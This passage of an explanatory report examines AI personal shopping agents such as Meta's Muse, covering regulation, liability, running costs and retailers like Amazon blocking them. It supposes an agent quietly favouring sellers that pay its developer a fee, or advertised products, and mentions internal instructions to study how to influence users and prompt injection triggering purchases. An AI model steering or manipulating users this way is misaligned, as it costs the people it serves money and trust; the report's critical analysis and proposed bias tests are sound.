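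Meta's planned fee on completed sales makes this a practical worry. Suppose Muse finds the same phone charger for $19 at a shop that pays Meta nothing and for $20 at one that pays a 5% fee. If it picks the second, the user loses $1 and Meta gains $1. The user will probably never compare prices, having got the right charger quickly. Across millions of purchases, a slight preference for shops that pay the fee would earn Meta a lot of money, and nobody would notice it from a single order.

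So far, this risk is inferred from incentives, not from a documented case of Muse steering anyone. But search provides a precedent. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above rival services, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. An agent may show only its choice, while search users could still scroll down to the other results.

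Walsh also cites internal instructions, which TIME obtained, that have Muse analyse how to influence its user's behaviour. There is an innocent reason for this, since an agent asked to get someone running three times a week has to work out whether they respond better to praise or to a deadline. But the same information would also help the agent sell them products.

Outsiders could test for bias quite easily by giving an agent hundreds of shopping tasks with identical goods at different prices, varying which shops pay a fee, and seeing whether its choices change. Meta could also make Muse show the cheapest option it rejected and disclose any fee in the approval request.

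### Why Europe had to wait

OpenAI and Google left the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK out of their first releases, and Belfiore found in August that Google had not explained why. Muse is now available in the UK but still not in the EEA or Switzerland.

Belfiore compares Google's decision with Apple's. In June, Apple indefinitely postponed its new Siri in the EU because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which would require Apple to give rival assistants similar access to its devices. The Act doesn't apply in the UK or Switzerland, so it can't explain a delay there. Privacy law is a more likely common cause, since all three places have strict general rules on personal data and the United States has no federal equivalent. This is an inference, and Google may also have started with fewer countries because it was short of computing power.

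The British release gives the best view of what regulators want. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, spoke to Meta before the launch. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) stresses that users and the wider public, which would include the dinner guests, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor the product and receive reports on it.

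Meta also revised Muse's terms of use after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law. *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (Radar Digital, 2026) says the authority did not specify which clauses had changed, so British users can't easily tell what they gained. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) says these two bodies and the Financial Conduct Authority published warnings within hours of the launch. Their joint forum had written to ministers about personal agents eight days earlier.

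The ICO's statement leaves Meta responsible for obeying the law and does not certify safety. The monitoring will depend partly on what Meta reports.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user usually pays first and then tries to get the money back. American law has long accepted that software can make a binding contract for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed that particular order. If an agent buys a blue sofa instead of a grey one, the sale is probably valid, and the buyer has to rely on the shop's returns policy or on cover such as Link's. British and EU buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. They can't do this with flights or with hotel rooms for fixed dates, which are among the most expensive things for an agent to get wrong.

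Protection against card fraud may not cover purchases made by an agent. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a card company could argue that someone who gave an agent permission to pay had authorised the purchase. That argument is weaker if a prompt injection caused the purchase, since a criminal arranged it and the user never wanted it. Courts have had little chance to settle the point. Approval requests protect the agent's developer as well as the user, because a user who approved a screen showing the shop, the item and the total will find it hard to blame the agent.

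A 2024 Canadian case suggests who might be responsible for what an agent agrees to in a negotiation. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds on bereavement fares, and a British Columbia tribunal made the airline pay compensation, rejecting its argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. By the same logic, the man selling the keyboard might have to honour the price Muse agreed, because Muse was speaking for him. He would then have to take up the loss with Meta, whose terms he had accepted.

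New EU rules that treat software as a product apply from 9 December. They let consumers claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data caused by a defective product. Someone whose agent wiped their family photos might have a case. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a trip an agent booked for the wrong weekend.

Financial services have stricter rules. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has warned companies to check whether their agents give financial advice, promote financial products or provide payment services. Calling themselves technology providers won't exempt them. An agent that finds a forgotten subscription probably falls outside these rules, but one that tells its user to move their savings may fall under them.

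### How willing people are to delegate

Surveys from before the 2026 launches suggest that people are more willing to accept help from AI than to hand over control to it. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 73% were willing to let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day activities. In a smaller American survey that year by Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops, about two-thirds said they would not let AI buy things for them, even to get a better deal.

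These figures measure opinions about a product hardly anyone had used, and people often change their minds once a product is familiar. Muse's users already shop with it and connect their bank accounts to it, but they chose to install it, so they were probably more trusting than average to begin with.

Personal agents can last without everyone's trust. If a third of American adults are willing to let AI shop for them, that is nearly 90 million people, many times the number who had set up Muse by October. But that would still leave out most adults, and Meta built Muse "for everyone". A theft that emptied real users' accounts could quickly reduce the number of people willing to use an agent. It might hurt Dots and Duet as well as Muse, since few people know how their safeguards differ.

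## Can they pay their way, and will other businesses deal with them?

A heavy user of a free personal agent probably costs its developer more than they bring in. Computing costs are falling fast enough for this to change within a few years. But Meta's plan to earn money from purchases also depends on shops giving Muse access, and Amazon, which handles about 40% of American online retail, has blocked it since September.

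### The economics of one user

A company's monthly profit on one user is the income that user brings in, less the computing the agent uses:

profit = S + rV + A − (gT + hH + d)

S is the subscription fee, V is the value of the purchases the agent completes, r is the share of V that sellers pay to the agent's developer, and A is any extra advertising income. For the costs, T is the number of tokens in millions and g is the price per million. Tokens here are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, not the access tokens that connect accounts. H is the number of hours the user's cloud computer runs, h is its hourly price, and d is the cost of storage.

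The investment bank Morgan Stanley has estimated Muse's costs. *用户增速骤降62%，摩根士丹利测算Muse每用户月成本最高130美元*, by 董, gives the bank's assumptions for someone who uses a quarter of Muse's free allowance, in 20 sessions a day of about ten minutes each.

| Cost | Assumption | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 108 million tokens at $0.225 per million | $24.30 |
| Cloud computer | 100 hours at $0.1217 per hour | $12.17 |
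| Storage | 7.5 gigabytes | $0.60 |
| Total | | $37.07 |

The bank's own total is $37.12, or $445 a year. Its estimates range from $3 to $130 a month, depending on use.

Morgan Stanley's analyst Brian Nowak regards $37 as close to an upper limit, because the calculation is based on Meta renting every cloud computer at Amazon's list price. But that affects only a third of the total. The rest is the cost of running the model, which is based on Meta's chips being busy 75% of the time. If they were busy half as much, running the model would cost about $49 a month instead of $24. The average user may still cost much less, because twenty sessions a day is a lot for someone who hands over two errands a week.

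### Could purchases cover the cost?

Meta has not published the fee it will charge sellers, so this estimate assumes 5%. If a user pays no subscription and brings in no advertising, the agent must complete $742 of purchases a month to cover a cost of $37.12. Only about a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, so each shopper would have to spend about $2,970 a month, or make nearly 15 purchases at the $200 average, which hardly any household does.

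On Meta's October earnings call, Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. At a tenth of the cost, each shopper would need to spend $297 a month, or about one and a half average purchases. That is still a lot, but plausible for a family that buys its groceries and flights through Muse. Meta's plan depends at least as much on the fall in costs as on people's willingness to shop.

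Zuckerberg said that in the first week Meta had to work with Stripe, its payments partner, to raise credit limits because spending volumes were "above what any of us expected". He gave no total, and spending could still have been small if Meta's forecast was cautious.

Meta's existing apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from each of Muse's American users, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn even more over time. 董 compares Muse's cost with Meta's worldwide average revenue of about $70 per user, but the American figure is the fairer comparison because Muse was then available only in North America. Still, Meta would receive nearly all of that money without Muse, and the money already has to pay for Facebook and Instagram, so Muse has to bring in new revenue.

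Some of it may come from advertising, even though Muse carries no ads. Zuckerberg said users will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other services to improve the posts and ads they see there. This would raise A in the formula, but only for users who opt in.

Morgan Stanley thinks Muse will not earn substantial income until late 2027 or 2028, when the bank expects companies to bid against each other for an agent's business, much as advertisers now bid for ad space. Bank of America doesn't expect substantial income from Muse before 2028.

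### Subscriptions and background checks

A subscription brings in money sooner. Morgan Stanley calculates that 50 million people paying $20 a month would add about 9% to Meta's earnings per share in 2028. But Muse's $20 plan allows 500 million tokens a week, and 董 calculates that a subscriber who used them all would cost Meta $488 a month for the model alone. The fee covers the cost of the model only if the subscriber uses at most about 4% of the allowance.

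Most subscription businesses can count on some customers who pay but rarely use the service. Such customers are less profitable for a personal agent provider, because the agent keeps checking their accounts at the provider's expense even after they have forgotten about it.

An agent's running cost depends heavily on how often it checks accounts. If each check uses 50,000 tokens, enough to read some new email and the agent's notes, it costs about one cent at Morgan Stanley's price. Checking every four hours then costs $2 a month, while checking every five minutes costs $97, even if the agent never finds anything to do. This helps explain why Duet checks accounts only every few hours and why, as Shao reports, the checks count against the subscriber's quota.

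OpenAI's pricing is good evidence that Dots have become cheaper to run. OpenAI first offered them on the Pro plan, partly because they used so much computing power, and extended them to the $20 plan nine weeks later. In Ortiz's report, OpenAI's Samir Ahmed attributed the change to better "token efficiency", meaning the model needs fewer tokens to do the same job. The change is weaker evidence that Dots make a profit at $20, because OpenAI was also competing with a free rival.

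Google offers its agent free in six countries, which is harder to interpret. The agent may be cheap to run, or Google may be willing to pay for it with search advertising revenue. Meta is open about subsidizing its agent, Muse. Zuckerberg said the strength of Meta's core business lets the company expand Muse before it pays for itself.

That works while Muse is small. One estimate put its audience in early October at 2.73 million daily users, who would cost Meta about $1.2 billion a year in Morgan Stanley's base case. A billion daily users would cost $445 billion a year, while the bank expects Meta's revenue for 2026 to be $256 billion. 董 adds that a billion users would need about 38 gigawatts of AI chips, and that Meta designed Hyperion, its flagship data centre, for about five. Meta cannot reach the billions of people Zuckerberg wants unless the cost per user falls a lot first.

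Morgan Stanley sees the expense as an advantage for Meta because smaller competitors can't afford it. The expense does keep them out, but Amazon could afford to lose money on Alexa for years, and Alexa still didn't become a good business.

### What a shop gains and loses

When an agent visits a shop in place of a person, the shop may gain an order it would otherwise have missed, or one it would have had anyway but without the advertising and impulse purchases that usually come with it.

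Suppose a large online shop makes $3 on a typical $50 order, plus $4 from brands that pay to appear in front of the shopper. An agent ignores the ads, so the shop loses $4 on each order from an existing customer who switches to the agent. It gains $3 on each order from a new customer the agent brings. The shop comes out ahead only if more than 57% of the agent's orders come from new customers. If the shop also pays a 5% fee, or $2.50 an order, the share has to exceed 93%.

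A small maker of dog leads, by contrast, sells no advertising, and few people would find it without help, so almost every order from an agent is a sale it would not otherwise have made. It should welcome agents as long as its profit on each sale is larger than the fee. Small sellers and large marketplaces can therefore disagree about agents and both be right about their own interests.

Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Herrera's sources say executives also worry about the quality of the products Muse would show people and about losing their direct relationship with customers.

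Other businesses profit from customers who do nothing, so an agent that cancels unused subscriptions hurts any company whose members forget to leave. The data firm TickerTrends found users reporting blocks at Netflix and Costco similar to Amazon's. 董 writes that telecoms companies have begun to route Muse's calls away from their human staff. If Muse is calling to haggle over a bill, the company pays for the staff time and then loses part of the bill.

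Banks have a similar reason for caution, because an agent might find their customers better interest rates elsewhere. Someone with $10,000 in an account paying 0.5% could earn another $250 a year at 3%. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, began charging the companies that fetch customers' account data, and Plaid, which connects bank accounts to Muse, agreed to pay. If banks charge per request, an agent that checks a balance every hour becomes more expensive to run.

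Fraud worries both shops and banks. They have spent years learning to block software that tests stolen card numbers or buys up concert tickets, and a personal agent can look much the same to them. A shop that blocks all automated visitors to keep out thieves also loses some genuine orders.

### Amazon against Muse and Perplexity

Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the app. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

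The complaint about identification is reasonable, because a shop can't judge or limit visitors it can't recognise. But Amazon has not always followed its own principle. Its "Buy for Me" feature buys goods from other companies' websites, and in January 2026 several small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order. The main American anti-hacking law punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the court treated the assistant as a tool, so the shopper was the one accessing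 Amazon. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling may do little for Muse. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon. The law firm analysis *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) stresses that the result depended on this arrangement and that a different design might lead to a different result. Muse's browser runs on a cloud computer in Meta's data centre, so a Meta machine contacts Amazon. A dot on its cloud computer works the same way, though a dot working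 on its owner's laptop looks more like Comet.

The court also left shops free to enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to the data company hiQ, which won an important anti-hacking ruling against LinkedIn but then lost on contract claims, ending the case with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon's new complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September, also relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, so it can keep blocking Muse by technical means even if it never wins a case.

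Amazon and Meta have since started to negotiate. Herrera reported on 25 November that they had met several times but had no deal, and that the main issues were search results and advertising. 李's *发布23天引爆消费级Agent！大摩深度解读“Muse 6大焦点问题* lists other points that Morgan Stanley expects them to settle, including which company is legally the seller, who controls the shopping experience and what data goes back to Muse. Each also needs the other's business, since Meta rents computing power from Amazon under a deal worth billions of dollars.

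### Instant Checkout, and the companies that opened up

OpenAI tried to earn a fee on purchases a year before Meta. Its Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Sellers paid a small fee on each completed sale, and OpenAI planned to add more than a million merchants that use Shopify. By March 2026 few of the Shopify merchants had joined, and OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout. It let merchants use their own checkouts and focused on helping people find products.

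Walmart's experience suggests why. It offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, and Walmart executive Daniel Danker said people were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. Shoppers may have trusted the website more, or wanted to add other things to their basket.

This is a warning for Meta, whose plan depends on the same kind of fee. But with Instant Checkout, shoppers still had to do the shopping themselves in a chat window, and it saved them only a few clicks at the end. Muse can search, compare and fill in the forms, which saves much more time. OpenAI has since returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, but has not yet announced a fee.

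Many companies would rather set rules for agents than block them. In January 2026 Google introduced a shared format for purchases by agents, developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The shop remains the legal seller, which addresses one point in the dispute between Amazon and Meta. Visa and Mastercard have built systems that give an agent its own payment credential, tied to the user's card and to spending limits. Visa has also worked on a way for an agent to prove its identity to a shop, which would help with both fraud and Amazon's complaint about agents that don't identify themselves. eBay was stricter, changing its terms in February to ban shopping agents that lack its permission.

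Meta also wants businesses to connect directly to Muse. 董 reports that Meta received more than 1,500 applications from developers in the week after it opened Muse Connectors, its system for making these connections. Applying takes little effort, so the applications are evidence of curiosity more than commitment. Direct connections would make Muse cheaper to run, because an agent needs far fewer steps to call a shop's software than to click through its website.

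### China's closed apps

ByteDance's phone assistant met the same resistance within days of its release in December 2025. People who let it operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, were logged out, and Alipay, Taobao and several banking apps restricted it too. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat, and then of banking and payment apps and some games. The apps' owners cited security, a fair concern about software that can see and tap everything on a screen, but they also compete with ByteDance.

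Some analysts therefore think Tencent is better placed than Meta. WeChat already contains millions of small programs for tasks such as ordering food and booking doctors, which an agent could use without clicking through web pages. Tencent would not need anyone's permission for these errands, and it could take its share through WeChat's payment service. But its agent might be no more welcome in Alibaba's apps than ByteDance's was, so a Chinese household could end up with a separate agent for each company's services.

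### Who controls the phone

Apple and Google decide what an app on their phones may do. On an iPhone, an agent from another company can't read the owner's text messages or operate other apps, and in most countries it can't replace Siri on the side button. Google can build Gemini into parts of Android that outside developers can't reach.

Muse and Dots avoid some of this by using a cloud computer, where they can handle email and shopping without the phone. They still depend on the phone for notifications, location and text messages. Siri could warn someone about a late train without the person opening an app, while Muse could do so only if the user had installed it, granted it permissions and left its notifications on.

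Apple has money at stake as well as control. It takes up to 30% of many digital purchases in iPhone apps. 董 reports that Laura Martin, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, estimates Apple could lose up to $10 billion a year in revenue if a fifth of App Store sales moved to Muse's connectors. A fifth is a large share to assume for an app that had been out for three weeks.

European law goes furthest in limiting this power. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to open phone features to rivals for free. In January 2026 the European Commission began specifying what Google must do for competing AI assistants on Android. So far the law has left Europeans with fewer assistants, because Apple's new Siri is still held back from the EU.

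American law is weaker on this point because it seldom forces a company to deal with its rivals. The US government sued Apple in 2024, accusing it of using its control of the iPhone to hold back competing products. In September 2025 a court barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, so Google can't pay Samsung to shut out a competitor. It can still give Gemini the best position on its own phones.

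Meta also controls a platform its rivals want to use. Starting in January 2026, it banned other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service. It let them back in Europe, for a fee, only after Italian and EU regulators intervened.

### Will customers force the shops to open?

Some optimists expect these blocks to be temporary because, if enough people shop through agents, a shop that refuses them will lose orders to one that doesn't. Morgan Stanley has forecast that agents will account for $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the total. Half of American holiday shoppers told the National Retail Federation in November that they planned to use AI in some way, though that includes asking a chatbot for gift ideas.

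Southwest Airlines offers a precedent. It refused for decades to sell through the big travel websites because it wanted customers to book directly. It joined Expedia in 2025, when its profits were under pressure. This suggests that a strong company can hold out for a long time but may give in when it needs the customers.

Agents do not yet bring in that much business. If a quarter of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by October each made one $200 purchase a month, they would spend $6 billion a year, about 0.5% of American online sales. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". In November he said Amazon might allow them in return for a "fair exchange of value". The recent fall in Muse's American downloads weakens Meta's position, because Amazon has less to fear from an agent that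 is gaining users slowly.

Meta may struggle to pay Amazon's price. In the example of the $50 order, the shop loses $4 of advertising whenever an existing customer switches to the agent, and Meta's 5% fee brings in only $2.50, so even handing over the whole fee would not cover the loss. The companies could instead agree that Muse will give weight to the products Amazon's advertisers pay to promote. Amazon would keep its income and Muse would gain access to the store, but someone who asked for the best phone charger might get the one whose seller has the biggest advertising budget.
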